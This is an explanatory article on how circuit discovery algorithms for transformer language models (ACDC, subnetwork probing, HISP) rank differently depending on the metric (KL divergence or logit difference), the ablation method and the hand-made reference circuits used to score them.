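# How circuit discovery algorithms rank under KL divergence, logit difference and different ablations

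## What circuit discovery algorithms are asked to do, and how their results are scored

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It assumes that a network uses only a small share of its components for any one narrow behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, proposed as the part that produces the behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. Several algorithms now automate the search, including ACDC, subnetwork probing, edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP with integrated gradients, and Edge Pruning. Papers that compare these algorithms rank them differently, which may be due partly to the algorithms themselves and partly to how each paper poses the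 problem and scores the results.

### The model as a graph

The networks in question are transformer language models, which take a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and return one number, the logit, for every token in their vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each model's layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position separately. Each component reads its input from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it.

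Since the stream is a running sum, a late component reads the total of everything that earlier components wrote. The graph's nodes are the heads and MLPs, and a separate edge runs from each earlier node to each later one, even when they are many layers apart.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the model used in most of this literature. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value, which determine where the head attends and what it copies), and each input receives one edge from the token embeddings and one from every head and MLP in earlier layers. That makes 31,320 edges into heads. The MLPs receive another 1,014, and the final logits 157. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923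 for the same model. The extra 432 edges amount to three per head, presumably the links from a head's three inputs to the head itself. By either count, a circuit of 325 edges leaves out 99% of the edges, and this share is called the circuit's sparsity.

### Running a circuit

The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A prompt that brings out the behaviour, like this one, is called a clean prompt. A corrupted prompt is a closely matched version that does not. For IOI, the corrupted prompt is usually the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store,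 Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.

To test a circuit, one first runs the whole model on the corrupted prompt and saves what every component writes. Then one runs the model on the clean prompt and interferes with each component's input. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \; i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u$$

Here $u$ runs over the earlier nodes, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. $z'_u$ is the saved output of $u$ from the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run, which can differ from its output in a clean run because $u$ may itself have received some corrupted inputs. The procedure reproduces the full model on the clean prompt when the circuit contains every edge, and on the corrupted prompt when it contains none. A circuit of a few hundred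 edges is faithful if it roughly preserves the model's behaviour on the clean prompt.

This is edge ablation. Many studies instead ablate whole nodes, which is cruder because everything downstream of a node receives the change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared strict edge-by-edge evaluation with a looser version that keeps all edges leaving any node where a selected edge starts. The looser version raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit's score can depend heavily on edges the algorithm never selected.

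### What to put in place of a removed edge

An ablation replaces an activation during a forward pass to remove the information it carries. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so researchers must choose a replacement. The comparisons mostly use three types of ablation. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes the component's average output over some dataset, and resample ablation writes the component's output on a corrupted prompt, as in the procedure above. Papers also call resample ablation corrupted, random, interchange or counterfactual ablation.

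*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output on a prompt $x$ into $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part specific to $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so it keeps whatever is constant across the prompts. Resample ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$ from a corrupted prompt $x'$, and it also keeps $\mu$ if the corrupted prompts are the reference set.

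In IOI, the constant part includes the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next. Under mean or resample ablation, the edges outside the circuit still carry this information, but under zero ablation the circuit has to supply it.

The choice of prompts determines what counts as constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name sentences rather than IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the repetition, which is a large part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. They also tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. Their explanation is that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a built-in offset.

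The choice of replacement value can change a circuit's score substantially. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that when only the circuit was kept, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases if everything else was replaced with zeros, and in 3% if it was replaced with resampled values. The higher figure is not necessarily more trustworthy. Some components lower the logit of the model's own answer, and zeroing those outside the circuit can raise that logit above its value in the intact model.

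Mean and resample ablation are relatively similar methods, and Hanna and colleagues expected them to give similar results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this on the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. Resample ablation gave systematically lower faithfulness than mean ablation, but the gap was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes, not edges. They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

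### KL divergence and logit difference

Suppose the circuit has run and produced its logits. One still needs a number for how close they are to the full model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two whole probability distributions. With $P(t)$ for the probability the full model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ for the circuit's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

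It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many prompts, and lower is better.

The logit difference involves only two tokens, the correct answer and a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Papers usually report a circuit's logit difference as a share of the full model's.

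These two measures can disagree completely. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and two candidate circuits (probabilities in brackets):

| | Mary | John | "the" | Logit difference | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 (84%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (11%) | 3 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 4 (12%) | 1 (1%) | 6 (88%) | 3, or 100% | 1.51 |
| Circuit B | 3.5 (82%) | 1 (7%) | 1.5 (11%) | 2.5, or 83% | 0.006 |

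A scores perfectly on logit difference, while B loses a sixth of the effect. By KL divergence, B is nearly indistinguishable from the full model and A is far off, because A would finish the sentence with "the". Both scores are valid, but for different questions. A keeps everything relevant to how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it lacks an essential part of how the model comes to say "Mary", which is whatever suppresses words that are not names.

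The example also shows that the metric and the ablation interact. Zero ablation removes the expectation that a name comes next, so it is more likely to cause a failure like A's than resample ablation from another sentence where a name should also come next.

The two metrics can agree on real circuits. Conmy and colleagues list five circuits for a Python task, some found by their algorithm and some by earlier manual work. Their KL divergences are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83, 1.1 and 1.2, and their mean logit differences are 0.58, 0.32, −0.62, −1.6 and −1.7, so both metrics rank the five in the same order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines this on a larger scale by counting the pairs of discovered circuits that each metric ranks in the wrong order. It distinguishes metrics that often swap nearly tied circuits from those that occasionally rank a much worse circuit first, which do more harm.

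### Why researchers disagree about the metric

The case for logit difference comes mostly from work on activation patching, which overwrites activations in one run with activations from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head matters for the output, but they think it does not belong in the IOI circuit, and subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that logit difference is close to linear in what components write to the residual stream, so it reflects partial contributions proportionally. They trust it most when metrics disagree. However, they warn that the score can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong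 answer's fell, and a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit.

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, so it applies to any next-token task. It also has a minimum of zero, reached when the circuit's output matches the model's, whereas a search that maximises logit difference can return a circuit that does the task better than the model it is meant to explain. Such a search can also remove components that work against the right answer, such as the two heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit and called Negative Name Movers. Deleting these heads increases the logit difference but moves the output away from the model's, so a search that minimises KL divergence has a reason to keep them.

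Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL divergence also registers a lot of irrelevant variation. It can also become infinite if rounding turns one of the circuit's probabilities into exactly zero where the full model's is positive. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values on Pythia-160M and therefore gives only logit and probability differences in its main results, though its KL experiments pointed to qualitatively the same conclusions. Zhang and Nanda call KL divergence a reasonable metric for circuit discovery.

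### The standard tasks

Three tasks come up often, and researchers had already worked out a circuit for each by hand. The score specific to a task is called its task metric.

- IOI: name the indirect object, as in the Mary and John sentence. The task metric is logit difference.
- Greater-Than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The task metric is probability difference, the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. The corrupted prompt has 01 as the last two digits of the start year.
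- Docstring: supply the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The model is a small transformer with four layers and no MLPs, the corrupted prompts have random variable names, and the task metric is again logit difference.

### Two yardsticks

One way to judge an algorithm is to compare its circuits with a reference circuit that researchers treat as correct. Conmy and colleagues' reference circuits have 1,041 edges for IOI, 262 for Greater-Than and 37 for Docstring. Most algorithms have a setting that makes the circuit larger or smaller. At each value, the true positive rate is the share of reference edges the algorithm recovered, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, ROC AUC, is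 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

An algorithm can have a high AUC and still return many wrong edges, because the reference circuit is only a small part of the graph. If an algorithm returns 1,000 edges for IOI and half of them are wrong, its true positive rate is 48%, but its false positive rate is only 1.6%, because nearly 32,000 edges are outside the reference circuit.

The bigger worry is the reference circuits themselves, which were found manually. Conmy and colleagues warn that these probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones, and their measurements support this. On their prompts, the IOI reference has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The Docstring reference scores −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favours a wrong variable name. The researchers who found that circuit had proposed these edges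 without the software to test them. An algorithm could score worse for finding a more faithful Docstring circuit.

Algorithms can also be scored without a reference circuit, by measuring how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves with a fixed number of edges. The comparison has to account for size because the full graph is trivially faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% from 1–2% of the edges. One algorithm may well score best at 100 edges and another at 1,000.

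"How much of the behaviour survives" has more than one formula. Wang and colleagues take the gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's, which was 0.46 out of 3.56, and so credit their circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues use a baseline. With $b$ for the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ for its score on corrupted prompts and $m$ for the circuit's score, faithfulness is

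$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

The normalised score is close to the plain ratio $m/b$ when the corrupted prompt leaves the two names about equally likely, because $b'$ is then near zero. The two scores differ more when the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles. For example, if $b = 3$, $b' = -3$ and $m = 2$, the plain ratio is 67% and the normalised score is 83%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same kind of normalisation with mean ablation, so its baseline is the model with everything replaced by its mean.

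Hanna and colleagues found circuits that overlapped heavily with a reference circuit but had poor faithfulness, and concluded that faithfulness should be measured directly rather than inferred from overlap.

### Where a choice enters

A comparison between algorithms therefore rests on four or five separate decisions, and papers do not always keep them apart:

- the search objective, the quantity an algorithm uses to decide which edges to keep;
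- the ablation during the search;
- the evaluation metric, which scores the finished circuit and may differ from the search objective;
- the ablation during evaluation, which may differ from the one in the search;
- the reference circuit, if there is one.

The last item depends on earlier choices of the same kind. Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit with logit difference as their measure and tested it with mean ablation of whole nodes. An algorithm that searches with KL divergence and resample ablation of edges therefore has to match a circuit that was built and tested with a different measure and a different kind of ablation.

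Using different ablations for search and evaluation can be enough to determine a circuit's score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation throughout its procedure for finding circuits. Under mean ablation, the Docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while a Docstring circuit for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

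## The 2023 ACDC comparison: three algorithms, two objectives, two ablations

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) and in the same paper compared it with two older methods, subnetwork probing (SP) and head importance scoring for pruning (HISP). They ran all three algorithms with two search objectives, KL divergence and each task's own metric, and tested each objective with both resample ablation and zero ablation. The best-performing algorithm varied across these four settings, even though the tasks and reference circuits stayed the same.

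### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output to the input. At each node it goes through the incoming edges, normally beginning with those from the latest layers. It tests each edge as follows:

1. It removes the edge temporarily, so that the edge carries the activation from the corrupted prompt.
2. It runs the model on every prompt in the dataset and computes the average KL divergence from the full model.
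3. It removes the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the circuit without the edge, the condition for removal is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.0575, the value used for one of the paper's IOI circuits, and the current circuit has a KL divergence of 0.10. If removing an edge would raise the divergence to 0.13, ACDC removes it, and the next test starts from 0.13. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence to 0.20, ACDC keeps that edge because the increase of 0.07 is above the threshold. A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. However, $\tau$ only limits the increase from each removal, so thousands of small increases can add up to a large divergence.

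Because ACDC works backward, it can remove whole unused branches in one pass. Once it has removed every edge out of a node, that node can no longer affect the output. Removing the edges into the node then changes nothing, so ACDC removes them too, at any positive threshold.

ACDC is slow because it tests each of GPT-2 small's roughly 33,000 edges separately. Conmy and colleagues cut one IOI run to eight minutes on an A100 GPU by treating each attention head as a single node instead of splitting it into query, key and value.

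ACDC's result can also depend on the order of its tests. Conmy and colleagues show this with a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, so either head alone can produce the output. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other is sufficient, and then has to keep the second, so the circuit it returns includes only one of the two inputs.

### Subnetwork probing: learning a mask

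Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, designed SP for a different purpose, to measure how much linguistic information, such as parts of speech, a pretrained language model already contains. The usual method is to train a small classifier on the model's activations, but a powerful classifier may learn the task by itself. They instead looked for a subnetwork within the model that could do the task with very little added on top. On pretrained models, this was more accurate than a small MLP classifier on every task they tried.

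SP finds the subnetwork by gradient descent. It gives each weight a mask $Z_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight by it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) writes out the formula for the mask:

$$S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i + \ln U_i - \ln(1-U_i)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\; 1.2\,S_i - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. $U_i$ is a random number drawn uniformly from that range, $\theta_i$ is the parameter that training adjusts, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the mask switches between its extremes. The second formula stretches $S_i$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to the range from 0 to 1. A mask can therefore be exactly 0 or 1 on a given draw, even though $S_i$ changes smoothly with $\theta_i$.

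Training minimises the model's loss under the masks plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the expected number of masks above zero. By the formula, a mask is above zero with probability $\sigma(\theta_i + \beta \ln 11)$. This probability is a smooth function of $\theta_i$, so gradient descent can reduce the number of active masks even though a count is not differentiable. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller subnetwork.

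Conmy and colleagues made several changes so that they could compare SP with ACDC. They dropped the classifier and replaced the original loss, the negative log probability of the right label, with KL divergence or the task metric. They also applied the masks to the outputs of components. If $C(x)$ is a component's output on the clean prompt and $C(x')$ its output on the corrupted prompt, the masked output is

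$$Z\,C(x) + (1-Z)\,C(x')$$

For zero ablation the second term disappears, which makes the procedure similar to the original method's shrinking of weights. At the end of training, each mask was rounded to 0 or 1.

SP adjusts all its masks together, whereas ACDC never reconsiders an edge after removing it. This didn't help SP with the OR gate. Like ACDC, it recovered only one of the two inputs, and it also included several nodes that play no part in the gate.

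### HISP: ranking components by gradient

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied how many attention heads a model can lose before its performance suffers. They scored each head's importance, sorted the heads by score and removed them one by one. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass over the data, so it is no slower than training. In the ACDC paper's code library, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the method's name is "sixteen heads".

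The score is an estimate of how much the output would change without the component. Let $\xi$ move a component's output gradually from its corrupted value ($\xi = 0$) to its clean value ($\xi = 1$). By the chain rule, the rate at which a metric $F$ changes with $\xi$ on a clean run is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the component's output, multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. Conmy and colleagues average the absolute value of this over $n$ prompts:

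$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\big)^{T}\,\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

For zero ablation, they leave out $C(x_i')$. They then normalise the scores within each layer, as Michel and colleagues did, and keep the $k$ highest-scoring components. The original method scored only attention heads, while this version also scores the MLPs and scores each head's query, key and value separately.

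The absolute value gives a head that works against the right answer the same score as one that supports it equally strongly. ACDC treats opposing heads quite differently when it searches by logit difference.

The score is only a linear estimate, so it can miss components whose effect has levelled off. In the OR gate with both heads switched on, a slight change to either head leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and HISP finds neither input. Under KL divergence, the gradient is zero for every component because the divergence is at its minimum on a clean run, and any nonzero value would be rounding error.

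### How well each algorithm recovered the reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues varied $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $k$ to get circuits of many sizes, and compared the circuits with the hand-made reference for each task. SP and HISP select nodes, so for these two they counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. These are the mean ROC AUCs over IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, worked out from the paper's separate figures for each task:

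| Search objective and ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, resample | **0.90** | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Task metric, resample | 0.67 | **0.82** | 0.79 |
| KL divergence, zero | 0.72 | 0.36 | **0.76** |
| Task metric, zero | 0.62 | 0.50 | **0.79** |

ACDC is first in one setting, SP in another, and HISP in both settings with zero ablation. The order also changes within single tasks. With resample ablation, the AUCs are:

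| Task | Search objective | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | **0.869** | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | **0.836** |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | **0.853** | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | **0.812** | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | **0.982** | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | **0.972** | 0.942 | 0.821 |

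With KL divergence, ACDC ranks first, SP second and HISP third on all three tasks. Logit difference reverses this order on IOI but leaves it unchanged on Docstring. Most of the change in scores comes from ACDC, which drops by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on Greater-Than. HISP scores slightly higher with the task metric on every task, and SP changes by less than 0.01 except on IOI, where it drops by 0.12.

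HISP recovers a reference circuit best when it searches with the metric that researchers used to build that circuit, as one might expect. ACDC does the opposite. It recovers the IOI circuit far better with KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues built that circuit with logit difference.

The complete reversal on IOI also depends on counting edges. Conmy and colleagues repeated the comparison on the nodes each algorithm recovered, which they considered fairer to SP and HISP. With KL divergence, the order on IOI was the same as for edges: ACDC 0.880, SP 0.842, HISP 0.668. With logit difference, SP (0.797) was only slightly ahead of ACDC (0.777), and HISP (0.728) was still last.

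ACDC's score of 0.461 on Greater-Than looks worse than guessing, which is strange because the paper's showcase result comes from the same task and objective. With $\tau$ at 0.01585 and probability difference as the objective, ACDC returned 68 edges, all in the reference circuit. They covered all five component types that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

Both results can be right. The reference circuit has 262 edges, so these 68 give a true positive rate of 26% with no false positives. The AUC also covers every other threshold. Conmy and colleagues joined the points on the curve pessimistically, which presumably means giving no credit for sizes between two circuits that the algorithm returned. If an algorithm returns only one circuit between the empty and the full graph, with 90% of the reference edges and half of the others, straight lines between the points give an AUC of 0.70,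 but pessimistic steps give 0.45. A low AUC can therefore come from large gaps between an algorithm's circuits, even if the algorithm didn't prefer the wrong edges.

The evidence also comes from small samples. The IOI runs used 50 sentences from one template, and the Greater-Than runs used 100 prompts. The AUCs have no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether ACDC's lead of 0.046 over SP on IOI would hold for a different set of sentences. The drops of 0.28 and 0.39 are much less likely to be due to sampling.

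Miller and colleagues object more generally to this kind of test. They found that the measured faithfulness of hand-made circuits depends heavily on details of the experiment, which earlier work did not take into account when scoring algorithms against these circuits. Conmy and colleagues' own measurements show that the reference circuits here differ a good deal in quality. The Greater-Than reference has a KL divergence of only 0.078 from the full model and a probability difference of 72%, against the model's 84%. The KL divergence is 0.44 for the IOI reference and 1.1 for the Docstring reference.

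### What goes wrong with logit difference

Conmy and colleagues' main explanation is that an algorithm can over-optimise logit difference, pushing it past the full model's value. In early experiments, they ran SP on IOI with logit difference as the objective and got circuits whose logit differences reached 20.0, compared with about 3.5 for the full model. A difference of 20 makes one name about 485 million times as probable as the other. These circuits did not resemble the reference. The plot they cite shows runs with zero ablation, so the choice of ablation may have contributed. ACDC's logit differences never exceeded 7.0.

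"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" considers three rules for deciding whether ACDC should remove an edge when the metric is not KL divergence. Let $F$ be a metric for which lower is better, such as the negated logit difference.

- Minimise the metric: remove the edge if $F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H) < \tau$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would contradict its own rule for KL divergence.)
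- Match the model: remove the edge if $|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(G)| - |F(H) - F(G)| < \tau$.
- Allow only small changes: remove the edge if $|F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H)| < \tau$.

Minimising KL divergence is the same as matching the full model's value, because the full model's divergence from itself is zero and no circuit can go lower. With logit difference, a circuit can outperform the full model, which the minimising rule rewards and the matching rule penalises.

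Conmy and colleagues found the matching rule unstable. Whether ACDC removes an edge depends on the circuit's logit difference when ACDC tests that edge. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.55, and removing a certain edge lowers the circuit's by 0.5. If the circuit is at 4.5, the removal brings it closer to the model, and ACDC removes the edge. If the circuit is at 3.0, the same removal takes it further away, and ACDC keeps the edge at any threshold up to 0.5. In an early run with a modified version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, on both sides of the model's value.

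The minimising rule discards negative components, such as the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Mover heads, at every positive threshold. The third rule uses only the size of the change, so in principle it should keep them. Conmy and colleagues did not solve their problems with this rule, but they thought it worth further work.

KL divergence does better with negative heads, but only at very low thresholds. At $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found nine of the reference circuit's 26 attention heads and no others, missing both negative heads. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the nine included the Previous Token Heads.) At $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC returned 443 edges, including edges between negative heads, but also a number of heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The nine heads out of 26 and 68 edges out of 262 that ACDC found are accurate but far from complete, although *Mechanistic Interpretability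 for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, credits it with rediscovering the complete circuits for IOI and Greater-Than.

Negative heads may also partly explain why HISP overtakes ACDC on IOI with logit difference. HISP ranks heads by the absolute size of their effect, so it doesn't discard them for being negative. Negative heads can't be the whole explanation, because two heads out of 26 are too few to account easily for a fall from 0.869 to 0.589, and the Greater-Than scores fall even further.

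KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, unlike logit difference. As used here, it also rewards a circuit for matching the model rather than for exceeding the model's logit difference. The AUCs can't separate the effects of these two differences. Doing so would require a stable version of ACDC whose objective is to match the model's logit difference.

Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence as the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. But they wrote that they could not draw general conclusions about the best method, because results varied across tasks and there were many design choices.

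### The Docstring circuits

Docstring is the task on which ACDC's AUC hardly depends on the objective. Conmy and colleagues also measured how well some of the Docstring circuits work, all with resample ablation:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
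| ACDC, KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Eight hand-picked heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The circuit found by searching with logit difference does better than the eight hand-picked heads on both metrics, with 79% fewer edges. It also shows no sign of over-optimisation, since it keeps two thirds of the model's logit difference. The 258-edge circuit, found by searching with KL divergence, has a larger logit difference than the full model.

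The three ACDC circuits have 34, 98 and 258 edges, and both metrics improve steadily with size, so we can't tell from the table which objective is better for this task. A fair test would compare circuits of about the same size from each objective.

It does show that a circuit can resemble the reference more closely than another circuit does and still perform worse. The 34-edge circuit most resembles the reference, and Conmy and colleagues describe the two as very similar, but both prefer a wrong variable name on average. The 98-edge circuit has nearly three times as many edges as the reference, so at least 61 count as false positives, yet it picks the right name.

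Some differences between the circuits are informative. ACDC found one head that the hand-picked set of eight lacked. The researchers who found the circuit by hand later added this head to improve the circuit's performance, and ACDC showed where it connects. ACDC also left out two hand-picked heads that did not matter on these prompts.

### Replacing removed edges with zeros

With zero ablation and KL divergence, the AUCs are:

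| Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | **0.792** |
| Greater-Than | **0.701** | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | **0.906** | 0.428 | 0.805 |

HISP has the highest average only because of its IOI score. ACDC leads on the other two tasks, though by only 0.008 on Greater-Than. With the task metric, ACDC again leads on Docstring, with an AUC of at least 0.92, but its overall average is 0.62, so it must average only about 0.47 on IOI and Greater-Than.

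SP's performance drops the most. Its AUC on Greater-Than falls from 0.806 to 0.163, even though Cao and colleagues originally designed it to shrink parts of the network towards zero. But they wanted to find a subnetwork that could do a task, and such a subnetwork doesn't need to match a circuit that researchers traced by other means.

HISP's scores barely change between the two ablations. With KL divergence, they are 0.805 on Docstring and 0.693 on Greater-Than under both, and they differ by 0.003 on IOI. This is odd because, according to the formula, a component whose output is the same on clean and corrupted prompts scores zero for resample ablation but can score highly for zero ablation. The two rankings of components should therefore differ somewhat, and agreement to three decimals on two tasks may mean that the runs shared a setting. Either way, HISP comes first under zero ablation because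 the other two algorithms get worse.

Conmy and colleagues concluded that zero ablation is misleading and that researchers should generally avoid it. The main exception was a pair of artificial transformers with known circuits. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly with zero ablation because nearly all of the transformers' weights and activations are already zero.

The low AUCs alone are weak evidence for this advice. Under zero ablation, a circuit also has to handle the sentence's grammar and predict that a name comes next. A search using zero ablation could reasonably return extra edges that do this, and each would count as an error against a reference circuit that leaves them out.

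One of the Docstring runs gives more direct evidence. Conmy and colleagues repeated the search that had produced the 98-edge circuit, keeping the objective and threshold but ablating with zeros. The new circuit was nearly twice as large, at 177 edges, and far worse on both metrics, with a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.895. If they also scored it with zeros, these figures partly reflect the damage that zeros do to everything outside the circuit. But the search also used zeros, and it failed to find a circuit that works with them. ACDC's AUC with zeros is above 0.9 on this task, so a good match with the reference edges is again weak evidence that a circuit performs well.

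### An earlier set of averages

Some accounts of this comparison give a different winner. An earlier version of the paper reported average AUCs of 0.692 for SP, 0.596 for ACDC and 0.407 for HISP across the three language tasks and the two artificial transformers, with resample ablation. The same average computed from the later table is 0.72 for ACDC, 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for SP, which moves SP from first to last.

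Atkinson and Prakash (2024) still quote the old figures, 0.596 and 0.692, in their seminar notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, and they name Docstring as one of ACDC's poor tasks. In the later table, Docstring is ACDC's best task, at 0.982. They conclude that ACDC's results are relatively poor and that the ACDC paper matters more for its framing, especially the idea of testing automated methods against known circuits.

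Parts of the paper's text also disagree with the later table. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC works better on Docstring with the task metric than with KL divergence, and that KL divergence was fairly effective on every task except Docstring. In the table, ACDC scores 0.972 on Docstring with the task metric and 0.982 with KL divergence. These passages probably describe the earlier results. The table is the better source, but the revision reordered all three algorithms, which is a reason for caution about small gaps.

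### A test without a reference circuit

Conmy and colleagues ran one more comparison, without reference circuits. The task was induction, or continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, after "A B … A", the model should predict "B". The model was a small transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, and its graph has only 305 edges. They ran it on 40 sequences of 300 tokens from ordinary web text and measured the output only where a pattern repeats.

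The ACDC paper plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges, up to 120. ACDC had a slight advantage over SP and HISP for circuits of more than about 20 edges, and it led with both resample and zero ablation. It also led in an earlier version of the paper, which scored the circuits by the negative log probability of the correct token instead.

ACDC loses first place under zero ablation when the score measures resemblance to a hand-made circuit, but not when it measures how much behaviour survives per edge. This fits the suspicion that the reference circuits partly explain ACDC's poor results with zero ablation. It isn't a clean test of that suspicion, because the model and the task changed along with the score.

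All three algorithms generally scored better on induction with zero ablation than with resampled values. This puzzled Conmy and colleagues, who expected zeros to do more damage. They suggest that zeros may disrupt negative components more than helpful ones, which would improve performance regardless of whether the algorithm found the right circuit.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also tests whether the algorithms find circuits that aren't there, by running them on "reset" networks. A reset network is the trained model with its weights shuffled within each layer, which destroys its ability to do the task but leaves many statistics of its activations roughly unchanged. With zero ablation, both SP and HISP improved their scores on the reset network, and SP also improved somewhat with resample ablation. This test doesn't depend on a reference circuit, so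 its results are stronger evidence against zero ablation than the AUCs are.

ACDC was less prone to this problem, but its results on induction depended on the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. Conmy and colleagues normally tested them from the highest index to the lowest. On induction they had to reverse this order to get ACDC's better results, although a head's index is an arbitrary label.

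## The Tracr models: when the right answer depends on the ablation

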